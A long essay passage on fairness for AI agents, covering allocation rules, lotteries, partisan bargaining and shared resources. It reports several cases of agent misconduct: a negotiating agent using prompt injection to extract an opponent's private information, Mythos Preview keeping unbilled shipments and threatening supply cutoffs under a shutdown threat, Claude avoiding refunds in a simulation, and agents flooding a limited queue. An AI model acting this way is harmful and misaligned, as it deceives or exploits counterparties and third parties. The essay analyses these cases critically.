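| A and B | 5 | 8 | 13 | No | No | Yes |
| Everything | 0 | 10 | 10 | No | No | Yes |

Person 1 values every item more than person 2 does, so giving person 1 everything produces the highest total value, 20, but leaves person 2 with nothing. Giving person 2 item A lowers the total to 17, and it is the only envy-free allocation. Person 1 values B and C together at 12 and A at only 8, while person 2 values A at 5 and B and C together also at 5, so neither prefers the other's share.

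Both of these allocations are Pareto efficient. If person 1 has everything, person 2 can gain only if person 1 gives something up. If person 2 has A, they can do better only by also getting B or C, which leaves person 1 with at most 7 instead of 12. Swapping A for B and C would leave person 2 equally happy and person 1 four units worse off. Pareto efficiency therefore gives no reason to prefer the total of 20 to the total of 17, and it excludes only one of the eight allocations.

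Maximin would choose a third allocation, giving person 2 both A and C. Each person would then have 7 units, even though person 1 would much rather have person 2's share. Despite the similar name, maximin would also give person 1 less than their maximin share of 8.

The sum and maximin both compare the two people's numbers directly. If the allocator instead asked each person to spread 20 points over the items, person 2's values would become 10, 6 and 4. Giving person 2 item A would then have the highest total, 22, and maximin would also favor it. The envy-free allocation is the same on either scale, and it has the highest Nash product both times. But giving each person the same number of points is still a choice, and it treats someone who badly needs all three items like someone who would mildly enjoy them.

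None of this helps choose among the forty applicants. As Hosseini explains, the weaker tests rule nothing out when each person can receive only one item. If the flat is ignored, no one envies the winner, so any choice of tenant is envy-free up to one good. Each applicant's maximin share is zero, because thirty-nine of the forty bundles would be empty. With several different flats, an allocator could try to reduce the number of people who envy someone, but with one flat that number is always thirty-nine.

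Another approach is to hide part of the allocation. Hosseini and his colleagues showed that, among n people, concealing who received n − 1 of the items is enough to ensure that nobody sees a share they prefer to their own. People in their studies judged this fairer than an allocation that was only envy-free up to one good. A public body should be wary of that finding, since applicants' contentment would depend on not knowing who received the hidden items.

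Hosseini cites a proof that, even with two people, no procedure for allocating several items can both guarantee envy-freeness up to one good and make it everyone's best policy to report their values truthfully. An agent that reported values for its owner might find profitable lies more reliably than the owner would.

### Money, taking turns and karma

Money lets people share an indivisible good as if it were divisible. Suppose two sisters inherit a piano, which the elder values at €600 and the younger at €400. If the elder keeps it and pays her sister €250, she gains €350 and the younger gains €250, and neither would swap places. The same is true of any payment from €200 to €300. But the elder sister must have the cash. Letting applicants for a subsidised flat buy out their rivals would defeat the purpose of the subsidy.

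If the same good becomes available repeatedly, people can take turns, as fishermen in Alanya, Turkey, do with their inshore fishery. But a simple rota doesn't account for urgency, so it may give someone the resource on the day they need it least.

In *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources*, Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2022) propose a currency that keeps the idea of turns but lets people choose when to use theirs. When two driverless cars meet at a junction, for example, each bids some of its passenger's karma points, and the higher bidder goes first. People lose points when they use the resource and gain them when they yield, so a passenger with time to spare can give way and save points for a morning when she is late for a flight. She cannot buy points with money, and exaggerating her hurry leaves her with fewer points for later.

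Karma has no value except the access it brings, so it is not obvious how people would bid. Elokda and colleagues prove that the system has an equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing only their own bidding. In their numerical study of users with similar needs, the allocation was efficient and fair over time, as long as users cared about the future. They know of only one concrete real-life example, a system in which American food banks bid "shares" for donated food. Business schools use a related method, giving students a fixed budget of tokens to bid for course seats, but students can still gain by bidding strategically.

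Karma suits people who have urgent needs about equally often. Ana weighs her need today against her own need next week, and nobody compares it directly with Ben's. Someone whose need is always urgent would run out of points, although Elokda and colleagues explore redistributing karma to address some differences between users. A kidney patient who yields may also die before she can use the priority she has earned. For a good that someone may need only once, the allocator needs a fair way to choose that doesn't depend on promising anything later.

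### Broome on claims and lotteries

In John Broome's theory, fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. Claims may come from need, a debt of gratitude, a property right or something else. Wintein and Heilmann (2024), in *How to be absolutely fair Part I*, illustrate this with a man who owes 20 to one creditor and 60 to another but has only 40 left. The two claims are equally strong, so each creditor should get the same fraction of what they are owed, which is 10 for the first and 30 for the second.

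On Broome's account, it would be just as fair for the debtor to pay the creditors 5 and 15 and keep the rest, because fairness concerns only how people fare relative to one another. Broome agrees that the debtor ought to pay all he can, but he treats this as a separate moral requirement. Wintein and Heilmann want to make it part of fairness, since a creditor who is owed 20 and gets 10 has a complaint however the other creditor fared. They distinguish such a claim from a claim to part of a joint product, where the right amount depends on everyone else's contribution. The applicants for the flat are less like the creditors, because the city does not owe any of them that flat independently of who else applies.

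The theory has a strange result when the good cannot be divided. If two patients have equal claims on one kidney, the only perfectly fair option is to give it to neither. Piller explains in *Treating Broome Fairly* that Broome still thinks the kidney should be used, because saving a life outweighs the unfairness. A lottery is then the next best option. Only one patient gets the kidney, but both have the same chance of getting it, which Broome calls "a sort of surrogate satisfaction".

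Many readers take this to mean that a chance is a small portion of the good. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, read Broome this way and use his theory to argue that algorithms should often draw lots. The philosopher Tim Henning objects that a chance of having a claim satisfied is no substitute for having it satisfied. A patient who loses the draw dies, just as she would have if the doctor had chosen the other patient. Piller replies that Broome's argument does not require chances to be worth anything in themselves. Giving people chances is one way of treating them, and a lottery treats the two patients equally in that respect, even though only one is saved. This seems the better defence, because it does not depend on the claim that each of the thirty-nine losing applicants received a fortieth of a flat.

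The argument also conflicts with one of Harsanyi's premises, that moral rankings follow expected utility. If housing Ana is exactly as good as housing Ben, the premise implies that tossing a coin is no better than just choosing Ana. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin toss is better because it is fair. Piller thinks Broome explained why.

### One person or five

Lotteries are harder to defend when one side has more people than the other. In a 1977 essay, the philosopher John Taurek imagined a drug that could save either one man, David, who needs all of it, or five other people, who each need a fifth. Lawlor's *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* sets out the case and the usual responses to it. Taurek denied that the numbers matter in themselves and said that he might flip a coin. According to Ben Bradley, the principle behind this is to give each person the greatest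 chance of survival that everyone else can also have. That chance is one half, because any increase for the five comes at David's expense.

Taurek's reason was that nobody suffers the sum of five deaths. Each of the six stands to lose one life, and he thought that adding up the losses treats people like valuable objects. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, reconstructs and disputes another of Taurek's arguments. Suppose we can save either one stranger's life or another stranger's arm. Taurek held that the second stranger would be permitted to save his own arm, and that our duty must be the same as his. It would follow that we have no duty to save the life. Parfit asks whether the stranger's position differs from ours, and an obvious candidate is that the arm is his. An agent acting for that man might inherit his permission, but an allocator does not act for any one person whose arm it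 could put first. Parfit also replies directly to the claim about numbers, arguing that more people count for more because each person counts equally.

A coin toss saves three people on average, compared with five if the allocator saves the larger group. A compromise is to draw one of the six names at random. If the name belongs to one of the five, the drug saves all of them, since they can share it. David then has a one-in-six chance, the others have five in six, and the average number saved is about 4.3. *A defence of weighted lotteries in life saving cases* (Saunders, 2009) argues for this kind of lottery on grounds of both fairness and Pareto efficiency. Lawlor also takes a middle position, arguing that numbers matter but are not always decisive.

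Broome would save the five, because he thinks the extra lives outweigh the unfairness to David. Fairness itself may also support saving the five, since that leaves one person out of six with nothing, while saving David leaves five with nothing. The Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, is about 0.17 if the five are saved and 0.83 if David is. But the variance is the same in both cases, so this argument depends on the measure. The argument from the number of lives is simpler and probably sufficient for an allocator with no special duty to David. There is still a case for a lottery when each option would save the same number.

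### When one claim is stronger

Broome's proportional rule suggests a weighted lottery when claims differ. If Ana's claim is slightly stronger than Ben's, she might have a 51% chance and Ben 49%. Broome thinks it implausible that a tiny difference should take Ben from an even chance to none. The drawback is that the person with the weaker claim wins nearly half the time.

The chance that the person with the weaker claim will win is harder to accept when the other claim is much stronger. The philosopher Brad Hooker imagines one person who needs a medicine to save her life and another who needs it to save his little finger. Hooker sees no reason to risk her life by giving the second person even a one-in-a-thousand chance. In Piller's version, both people would benefit equally. Two colleagues finish a job early and only one may go home, but one has done nine times as much work as the other.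 A lottery with odds of 90 to 10 gives the shirker one chance in ten of the afternoon off, which would be seriously unfair to the colleague who did most of the work.

Piller argues that Broome's theory, properly understood, does not recommend that lottery. On this reading, we have to compare two kinds of unfairness: taking away the weaker claimant's chance, and risking an outcome in which the weaker claim wins. As the gap in strength between the claims grows, the chance taken away gets smaller and a win for the weaker claim gets worse. A lottery is therefore fair overall only for claims of roughly similar strength. The theory sets no cutoff for "roughly similar", so people have to judge that case by case.

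Weighted lotteries also work badly in large pools. If one of the forty applicants has a claim twice as strong as everyone else's, a lottery weighted by strength of claim gives her 2 chances in 41, or just under 5%, so someone with a weaker claim will almost certainly get the flat. Jain and colleagues therefore propose a partial lottery, which gives some places outright to the people with the strongest claims and draws lots only among those near the cut-off. They would hold a lottery between two kidney patients with survival chances of 0.51 and 0.49, but not if the chances were 0.99 and 0.01.

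### When scores differ by less than their error

Suppose the city's algorithm scores the strength of each applicant's claim to the flat, and the top two get 71 and 70. Either score could be wrong by four points. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025), in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, prove that error alone is not a reason to draw lots. If the algorithm has a full probability model of its errors, some fixed choice always has the highest expected utility, because a lottery's expected utility is an average over the options in it. If the applicant with 71 is 55% likely to have the stronger claim, choosing her is right 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

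Their own case for lotteries applies when nobody can supply such probabilities and the city knows only that the two ranges overlap. Choosing the applicant with 71 might then be wrong every time, whereas a coin toss picks the stronger claim half the time, whichever applicant has it. Goldberg and colleagues developed a method that sets each candidate's chances to maximise the expected number of top candidates chosen in the worst case the ranges allow. This method applies maximin to uncertainty, so it is open to Harsanyi's complaint about refusing the Chicago flight. The complaint is weaker here, because the traveller knew that crashes were rare and the city has no comparable figure.

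Broome's reason for a lottery would hold even if the scores were perfectly accurate. Two people with scores of 71 and 70 would have nearly equal claims, and the person with 70 could object to having no chance.

Jain and colleagues give another reason for lotteries, which applies when many decision-makers rely on the same system. If every employer screens applicants with the same software, someone whom it slightly underrates will be rejected everywhere. They cite a report that more than 60% of Fortune 100 companies use the same hiring vendor. In one of their simulations, a partial lottery lowered the expected success rate of the selections by about 2% but cut the proportion of people whom everyone rejected by more than 20%, when there were at least three decision-makers.

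They also used Swiss unemployment records from 2003 to test how much a lottery would reduce accuracy when the aim was to help people who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. Choosing the quarter of people with the highest predicted risk was right about 63% of the time. Drawing lots for half the places among people near the cut-off lowered this by 0.8%. The researchers then trained eleven versions of a model on different samples of the data and held a lottery only among people whom the versions classified differently. For one type of model, this randomised almost a third of the places and lowered accuracy from 64.3% to 64.1%. The loss was small partly because the predictions barely separated these people. Where scores are more accurate, a lottery over the same people would reduce accuracy more.

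The applicant with 71 can still reasonably object that the city chose to ignore evidence, however weak, that her claim was stronger. She might also say that it should have sent someone to look at both applicants' housing. A lottery can become an excuse to stop gathering evidence, although British officials have noted the opposite risk, that panels waste time inventing distinctions between applications of similar quality. A lottery also doesn't correct for bias. If the algorithm underrates some group by ten points, a draw among people within four points of the top will exclude most of that group.

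A lottery between the applicants scoring 71 and 70 seems right if the city has no trustworthy estimate of the odds and further checks would tell it little. The city should explain that it is using a lottery because the claims are close, not because a lottery will pick the better tenant. The same reasoning doesn't extend to every uncertain decision. Jain and colleagues exclude criminal justice, because a defendant is entitled to a judgment on the facts of her own case and is not competing with other defendants for a verdict.

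The city would also have to decide who enters the draw. Research funders have faced this problem since New Zealand's Health Research Council began using lotteries in 2013. Many draw among all proposals above a quality threshold, so a clearly better proposal can lose to a worse one. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (2021) proposes a narrower lottery that accounts for uncertainty in the rankings. The Swiss procedure funds proposals whose whole range of likely quality lies above the funding line, rejects those whose whole range lies below it, and enters the rest in a draw with equal chances.

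This creates a new sharp cutoff at the edge of the draw. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) reports that under existing lottery designs, changing one review by one point could shift an applicant's chance of selection by more than 30 percentage points in data from the Swiss funder and two machine-learning conferences. The paper proposes a lottery in which chances rise gradually with the score. Under such a rule, a one-point error in the score of an applicant near the edge would only slightly change her chance of getting the flat.

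## Agents that bargain for one person

The city's allocator owes all forty applicants equal consideration, but the agent selling the bicycle works only for the seller. If it accepts a lower price to be fair to the buyer, the seller loses money. Many people would call that a betrayal, and the usual defence of partisan bargaining explains why.

### The argument for loyalty

The defence of agents that bargain for one person rests on three premises: an agent owes its principal undivided service, the other side has its own agent, and competition makes hard bargaining by each side benefit people in general. If all three are true, the seller's agent should get the highest price it can and leave the buyer's interests to the buyer's agent.

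An agent that serves only the seller is easier to hold to account, which matters because the seller can't watch the bargaining. Tomašev and colleagues describe agents that trade at a scale and speed beyond direct human oversight. If an agent that is free to be kind to the buyer sells the bicycle for $55, the seller can't tell whether the low price came from kindness, bad bargaining or a weak market.

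The premise about the other side's agent is about division of labour. The seller's agent has interviewed the seller and knows almost nothing about the buyer. If it tried to look after the buyer too, it would have to guess what he needs, while his own agent could ask him.

In a competitive market, a seller whose agent asks too much loses the sale to someone who asks less. In the 1950s the economists Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu put this old idea into mathematical form. They showed that a market of self-interested traders reaches a Pareto-efficient allocation under certain conditions, including that every trader is too small to move prices and that trades don't harm outsiders.

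### What lawyers may do for a client

Lawyers are the usual model for this kind of loyalty. Henry Brougham, who defended Queen Caroline before the House of Lords in 1820, declared that an advocate knows only one person in the world, his client. Modern rules limit that loyalty. The American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which most American states have adopted in some form, let the client decide whether to settle but forbid lawyers to lie to the other side about material facts. Under the official commentary, remarks about the price a client would accept ordinarily don't fall under this ban, because negotiators don't take them as statements of fact. A lawyer selling the bicycle could claim that her client would never accept less than $70, but not that the brakes were new if they were worn.

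Lawyers' freedom to bluff in negotiations depends on both sides knowing the convention. A buyer haggling with a chatbot may not know it and may believe what the chatbot says about the seller's minimum. The chatbot can usually protect that minimum by declining to reveal it, so the convention among lawyers is a weak reason to let software bluff.

Lawyers and trustees are fiduciaries, people whom the law requires to put someone else's interests before their own. A trustee may not buy trust property cheaply for himself, and one with several beneficiaries must treat them impartially, which makes him more like the city's allocator. These duties mostly stop fiduciaries from serving themselves or a rival, and they don't permit fiduciaries to mistreat outsiders. An agent acts on authority from its principal, and the seller cannot give authority she lacks. If she may not lie about the brakes, neither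 may her agent, even though it works only for her.

A Minnesota case shows how far a lawyer's loyalty to a client can go within the rules. David Spaulding was badly hurt in a car crash in 1956, and his father sued on his behalf. A doctor working for the defence found an aortic aneurysm, a life-threatening condition that the crash might have caused and that Spaulding's own doctors had missed. The defence lawyers didn't tell him and settled for $6,500. In *Spaulding v. Zimmerman* (1962), the state's supreme court upheld a decision to set the settlement aside, in large part because Spaulding was a minor and a court had approved the deal without knowing about the aneurysm. But it accepted that the lawyers might have had no duty to tell him. The Model Rules now allow a lawyer to reveal a client's secrets to prevent a reasonably certain death, but don't require it. Few people would want an agent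 bargaining for them to keep quiet in those circumstances out of loyalty.

### When the other side has no agent

Lawyers have extra duties when the other side has no lawyer. Under the Model Rules, they must not pretend to be neutral, and they must try to correct an unrepresented person who misunderstands the lawyer's role. By the same standard, a shop's chatbot shouldn't let a customer believe it is looking for the best deal for him.

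In many negotiations only one side has an agent. *The Dot and the Swarm* describes personal agents such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots, which connect to a person's accounts and react to what they find there. Muse noticed that the author's airline credit was about to expire and, when asked, contacted the airline to request an extension. The author expects such agents to overwhelm customer-service staff by haggling through phone and chat lines made for people. The airline can protect its own interests, but the employee answering the chat has no agent and may be dealing with a program that can keep haggling indefinitely. An agent that is honest and polite to her can still press the airline for the extension, so the passenger loses almost nothing.

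Having an agent does not always protect a person. Michelle Vaccaro, now at Harvard Business School, analysed more than 180,000 negotiations over matters such as job contracts and leases between AI agents in a competition at MIT. According to Clubic, a French technology site, one of the most effective agents used prompt injection, hiding instructions in its messages to make the opposing agent reveal private information. A buyer whose agent reveals his maximum price may be worse off than if he had haggled in person.

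### Splitting the gain

If agents aimed for a fair price instead of favoring the person they represent, the natural candidate would be an equal split of the surplus. If a seller will accept $40 or more for a desk and a buyer will pay at most $60, the surplus is $20. At a price of $50, each side gains $10. This price also maximizes the Nash product, which is the two sides' gains multiplied together, or (p − 40) × (60 − p) at price p.

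If the buyer can get an identical desk elsewhere for $50, he will not pay this seller more than that. The surplus from dealing with her is then only $10, and an equal split puts the price at $45. Each side gains $5 compared with their best alternative. Compared with having no deal anywhere, though, the buyer gains $15 and the seller only $5. An equal split of the surplus therefore still favours the person who had the better alternative.

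In some bargaining models, the price would stay at $50 here, because an alternative affects the price only if it beats the deal the two sides would otherwise make, and the other shop's $50 only matches that deal. If the other shop charged $44, the price in these models would fall to $44, whereas splitting the remaining gain would bring it down to $42.

People can also have poor alternatives because they are in trouble. Suppose the buyer has nowhere else to go and would pay up to $60, but the seller's rent is due tomorrow and she would take $20 today. Splitting the difference gives a price of $40, which is $10 less than she would have got without the rent to pay. On paper each side gains $20. An agent that always splits the difference will therefore pay desperate people less. Anyone who objects to the $40 needs a standard for the starting points, such as the usual market price. A bargaining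 agent could probably not go much further without knowing a good deal about both people's lives.

Equal splitting also rewards lying. Suppose the seller's agent asks for the buyer's maximum and proposes the midpoint. If the buyer's agent answers $46 instead of $60, the price drops from $50 to $43, and the seller loses $7 because her agent can't check the answer. Appeals to fairness can work similarly. Employees often got discounts from the shopkeeper in Project Vend by complaining that it was unfair for a colleague to have a code when they had none. The best practical argument for loyalty is probably that a policy of sharing moves money toward whoever is most willing to lie, as long as an agent can't verify what the other side tells it.

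### When hard bargaining loses the sale

But an agent's loyalty to one side can also prevent a sale that could have benefited both. Suppose the agent selling the desk thinks the buyer is equally likely to have a limit of $60 or $48, and it can name only one price, which the buyer will accept or reject. Asking $48 always sells the desk and gains the seller $8. Asking $60 gains her $20 but sells the desk only half the time, for an average gain of $10. A loyal agent therefore asks $60. If the buyer's limit is $48, the desk goes unsold even though he would have paid $8 more than the seller needed, and that surplus is lost.

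A better bargaining procedure would save some of these sales but not all. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when both sides keep their valuations private and gains from trade are uncertain, no voluntary bargaining procedure can secure every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy. Shahidi and Rusak expect AI agents to make markets more efficient in some ways, by lowering transaction costs, and less efficient in others, by adding friction. Lower transaction costs would lead more people to bargain, but each side would still have the same reason to hide what it would accept.

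### Charging each buyer the most they will pay

A seller's agent that knew every buyer's maximum price would never lose a profitable sale. Suppose three buyers would pay at most $10, $8 and $5 for a good, and each unit costs the seller $4. The table compares ways of pricing the good, assuming people buy when the price equals their maximum.

| Pricing | Units sold | Seller's gain | Buyers' gain | Total |
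|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 for everyone | 1 | $6 | $0 | $6 |
| $8 for everyone | 2 | $8 | $2 | $10 |
| $5 for everyone | 3 | $3 | $8 | $11 |
| $8, but $4.50 for the third buyer | 3 | $8.50 | $2.50 | $11 |
| Each buyer's maximum | 3 | $11 | $0 | $11 |

If the seller must charge everyone the same price, her most profitable price is $8. She sells two units for a gain of $8, the first buyer gains $2, and the third buyer buys nothing. Charging each buyer their maximum adds a third sale and raises the total gain from $10 to $11, but the seller takes all of it. This is an improvement if judged by total surplus alone. It is also Pareto efficient, but so is charging everyone $5, which gives the buyers $8 of the same $11.

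Charging people different prices can help some of them without hurting anyone. If the seller charges $8 but lets the third buyer have the good for $4.50, as a cinema does with student tickets, she and the third buyer each gain 50 cents compared with the single price of $8. The trouble with charging each buyer their maximum is that it takes away the $2 that the first buyer used to keep. That buyer may be rich, or may be a parent who badly needs the good and has borrowed to pay for it, and the agent can't tell which from a willingness to pay $10.

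Competition would fix much of this. If a second seller with the same costs entered the market, the two would undercut each other until the price was close to $4, and the buyers would keep nearly all of the $11, even if both sellers knew exactly what each buyer would pay. So the premise about competition is true where buyers can easily turn to a rival, and a partisan agent does little harm in those markets. The same partisanship can leave buyers with nothing when there is only one seller. In *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014), the philosopher Joseph Heath argues more generally that pursuing profit is morally justified because competitive markets benefit everyone, so firms should not profit from the failures that prevent this, such as hidden information or pollution.

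A buyer facing a single seller may get the most protection from an agent loyal only to him. The seller can charge the highest price he would pay only if she knows what it is, and an agent that also cared about her profits would have some reason to tell her.

### What a sharing instruction cost in Project Swap

None of this shows how much a principal loses when an agent gives some weight to other people. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) offers one measurement. Employees in six offices, 201 people by Clubic's count, each brought in a book they wanted to give away and talked with Claude for about five minutes about what they like to read. An agent running on Claude then bargained for each of them with their colleagues' agents on a shared trading floor. The aim was for each person to end up with a book they liked.

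Half the agents had instructions to be ruthless, as Clubic describes it, while the other half also had to make sure everyone went home with a book. Those with the extra instruction accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often. Yet the ruthless agents scored only 0.02 points higher, on a measure based on Claude's ranking of the books. Using Opus instead of Haiku, a smaller Claude model, raised the score by 0.12 points. Anthropic also re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the choice of model affected the results more than the instructions did. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports a similar finding for Project Deal.

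Accepting lower-ranked books twice as often did little harm, possibly because such concessions were rare to begin with. If five agents in a hundred would have accepted a worse book anyway, doubling the rate adds only five more. The size of each concession matters too, since someone who gets their fourth choice instead of their third may hardly notice.

The participants also ranked ten books themselves, which let Anthropic check how well the agents understood their preferences. An agent's ranking matched its person's on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for so short a conversation. It still concludes that the market fell short mostly because of what the agents didn't know about the participants, since the agents traded well.

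This makes the figure of 0.02 harder to interpret. If the score came from Claude's ranking, it measures how much people lost under the sharing instruction according to the model's estimate of their tastes. When an agent gave up one book for another so that a colleague would not go without, its person may have lost nothing, because they may have preferred the second book anyway. A ruthless agent may have fought hard for a book that its person didn't want. A few more minutes of conversation might have helped the participants more than either instruction did.

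Participants lost little from the sharing instruction in this exchange, but the exchange had features that made small losses likely. Everyone brought a book, so there were enough for all, and a swap can leave both people with something they like better. In the sale of the desk, by contrast, the seller loses every dollar her agent concedes. The instruction also asked only that the agents see that everyone got a book, which is far less demanding than dividing the gains equally. The participants were colleagues trading things they already wanted to give away, and nobody's income depended on the result. The same instruction in an agent negotiating a salary might cost a worker thousands of dollars a year or nothing, and we can't tell which from a book exchange.

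### What developers ask of their agents

In its constitution for Claude, as of June 2026, Anthropic distinguishes acting for someone from giving weight to their interests. When Claude negotiates for one person, it should be honest and considerate toward the other party "without representing their interests in the negotiation". It should be courteous to other AI agents that maintain basic courtesy, but can treat them with suspicion if they become adversarial. It should treat instructions in their messages as information, not commands. This last rule is aimed at the kind of trick that won negotiations in Vaccaro's competition.

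An agent that must be "considerate" presumably can't bully the buyer, but it may or may not be allowed to sell him the desk for $60 when he doesn't know that the shop next door charges $50. Anthropic generally ranks ethical conduct above helpfulness, so a seller can't simply order Claude to deceive the buyer. But the company also prefers cultivating good judgment to writing strict rules, and sensible people could disagree about this case.

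A customer has stronger protection if he talks to a shop's assistant himself than if he sends his own agent. The shop is then the operator and he is the user, so both are Claude's principals. *Claude's Constitution is an excellent guide for humans too*, a forum post that collects rules from the document, includes two that apply here. Operators may limit or adjust Claude's help, but may not turn Claude against the users it is dealing with. Claude also must not manipulate users against their own interests, for instance by creating false urgency. If the customer sends his own agent, the shop's assistant must still be honest and considerate towards him but no longer has to serve him, which is reasonable if his agent is good enough to protect him. When he talks to the assistant himself, though, it has two principals who want different prices, and neither gets the undivided service that the loyalty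 argument requires.

OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, ranks instructions in a chain of command, with OpenAI's rules first, then developers' instructions, then users'. Text from elsewhere, such as a web page or tool output, has no authority by default. A ranking like this helps keep an agent from changing sides during a negotiation, but it doesn't determine how much of the gain the other side should get.

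Anthropic may be working on more specific guidance. In October 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that the company was preparing what it calls "negotiating norms". Two people familiar with Anthropic's thinking said it was asking law firms how lawyers represent their clients while still honouring fair outcomes, according to NDTV Profit's account of the report. The company is also reportedly considering how often an agent should consult its user during a negotiation, and how an agent can judge whether another AI is reliable without becoming increasingly suspicious. Anthropic declined to comment, so these details come only from anonymous accounts of unfinished work.

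One proposal is for agents to carry a digitally signed document that confirms the user's instructions and goals and the rules the agent must follow. Clubic compares this to the French law of mandate, in the Civil Code since 1804, under which someone who acts for another may not exceed the authority they were given. The document would let the buyer's agent check that the seller's agent has the authority to sell. It wouldn't stop either agent from lying about prices, since neither the buyer nor the seller would want their price limit written in a document the other side can read. But it could list tactics the agent may not use.

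### People outside the deal

Even two honest agents can make a deal that harms someone else. Suppose a retailer's agent bargains a factory down from $6 a shirt to $5, and the factory recovers the dollar by making its workers stay late without pay. If the lost time is worth $1.50 a shirt to the workers, the retailer gains $1, the factory is no worse off, and the workers lose more than the retailer gains. The surplus from the trade excludes this loss because it includes only the buyer's and seller's gains. The conditions for an efficient market rule out such harm to third parties, so the competition premise can't justify the deal.

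Loyalty to the retailer can't justify it either, because the retailer has no right to the workers' unpaid time. It is harder to decide how much responsibility the agent bears. Anthropic's constitution treats harm that Claude does directly as generally worse than harm that occurs through someone else's free choice, and here the factory's owner chose to withhold the pay. The constitution also compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect others. That comparison works well for a builder, because building codes are detailed and inspectors enforce them, but a purchasing agent may be buying from a country where nobody enforces the labour code.

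The agent usually can't see what happens in the factory, and it would be useless if it had to investigate every supplier. But it can check whether a price covers the supplier's basic costs. If cloth and legal wages come to $5.40 a shirt, an offer to sell at $5 suggests that somebody is going unpaid, and the agent should tell the retailer so before it signs. If the retailer tells it to go ahead anyway, the agent should probably refuse, as a decent human buyer would.

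Building consideration for others into a purchasing agent would not help when the harm comes from many deals at once. A thousand agents might each ask for a few cents off, too little to raise suspicion, and together push a factory into cutting pay. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) asks whether people harmed by the combined actions of many agents can reach someone with the authority to put it right. A worker in this factory could complain to her employer or a labour inspector, but hardly to the agents or their owners. A wage floor would protect her better than a more considerate purchasing agent would.

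### What a representative agent owes the other side

One can reject the pure loyalty argument and still hold that an agent should work for its principal, while owing a few duties to everyone else. This is a more modest position than requiring agents to split every surplus. The most plausible candidates are to be honest, not to exploit error or distress, and to make further concessions only with the principal's consent.

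Honesty is the easiest to defend. The seller's agent should say nothing false, even about her minimum, and should make clear whom it works for. It doesn't have to volunteer that she would take $40, but it should mention a danger the buyer can't see, such as a crack in the bicycle's fork, for the same reason that somebody should have told Spaulding about his aorta. The seller may lose a sale, but she had no right to make it by hiding the danger.

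Recent tests suggest that the duty not to exploit errors or dependence needs to be stated. According to investingLive's *Cutthroat optimization is the hidden risk in Mythos and future AI models* (2026), Anthropic told its Mythos Preview model in one internal test to maximise profits relative to competitors and warned it that underperformers would be shut down. The model had not been told to be ruthless, but it kept extra shipments that a supplier had not billed it for. It also turned a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer and threatened to cut off supply to control prices. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 avoided paying refunds in a simulated vending business. These were simulations, and an instruction to beat the competition or be shut down encourages harsh behaviour. But a company might well give its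 purchasing agent a similar goal without expecting it to behave this way.

In 1986 the American Bar Association's ethics committee considered a lawyer who notices that the other side has accidentally left an agreed clause out of the final contract. It advised the lawyer to point out the omission and said the lawyer need not consult the client first, because the client had no right to profit from a typing mistake. Keeping unbilled goods seems wrong for the same reason.

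Knowing more than the other side is different. In *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817), a New Orleans merchant learned early that the war with Britain was over and bought tobacco before the news spread and the price jumped. The US Supreme Court held that he had no duty to tell the seller. The legal scholar Anthony Kronman argued in 1978 that the law should let people profit from information they worked to acquire, because otherwise they would stop looking for it. His argument would allow an agent to use its research into desk prices, but it doesn't support keeping a shipment that arrived without a bill, because doing so takes no research and society has no interest in encouraging it.

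Bargaining with someone in distress is a harder case. The seller whose rent is due is better off with $40 than with no sale, and the buyer was free to ignore her advertisement. It seems strange that ignoring her would be permissible while a deal that helps her would be wrong. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer's *Exploitation* (1996) discusses this puzzle at length. One workable answer is that an agent may bargain as hard with her as with anyone else but may not use her trouble against her. If it would have offered a comfortable seller $50, it should offer her $50 too. The agent doesn't have to assess her whole life to do this, only ignore what it has learned about the rent. A very strict duty could lead buyers to tell their agents to avoid people in difficulty, but treating her like any other seller gives them little reason to.

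The principal should decide whether to give anything beyond these duties. Agents in Project Swap could barely predict which novel someone would like, so it would be rash to let an agent infer from a short chat how generous someone is. Asking before every offer would defeat the purpose of having an agent, but the seller could set a limit in advance, such as taking up to $5 less from a student. The agent could then use that allowance and tell her afterwards. If she doesn't mention a discount, the agent should get her the best price it honestly can, and she can still give the buyer $5 when he collects the bicycle.

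## Agents that cooperate over a common resource, and agents that collude

When the bicycle agent concedes to the buyer, its owner loses money and the buyer gains it. But when loyal agents draw on a common resource, they can leave all their owners worse off. If every farmer's irrigation agent pumps as much as suits its own farmer this year, the aquifer runs dry and every farmer loses, even though the agents did as they were told.

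Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a small case in which agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that checked the queue 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117.

### Why unconditional sharing fails

A social dilemma is a situation in which everyone does better if all contribute, but each person does better still by not contributing while the others do. Suppose four agents each hold 10 units for their owners, and each can put its units into a pool or keep them. The contributions double, and all four owners split the pool equally, whether or not their agents contributed.

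| Agents that contribute | Each contributor's owner ends with | Each free rider's owner ends with |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | – |
| 3 | 15 | 25 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 1 | 5 | 15 |
| 0 | – | 10 |

Everyone ends with 20 if all the agents contribute and with 10 if none do. But when an agent contributes 10, its owner gets back only 5 of the resulting 20. So keeping the 10 leaves its owner 5 better off, whatever the other agents do.

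Building some agents to contribute unconditionally doesn't solve this. If two of the four always contribute, the other two can keep their money and still end with 20, as much as they would get if everyone cooperated, so they have no reason to change. The owners of the generous agents end with 10, the same as if nobody had contributed.

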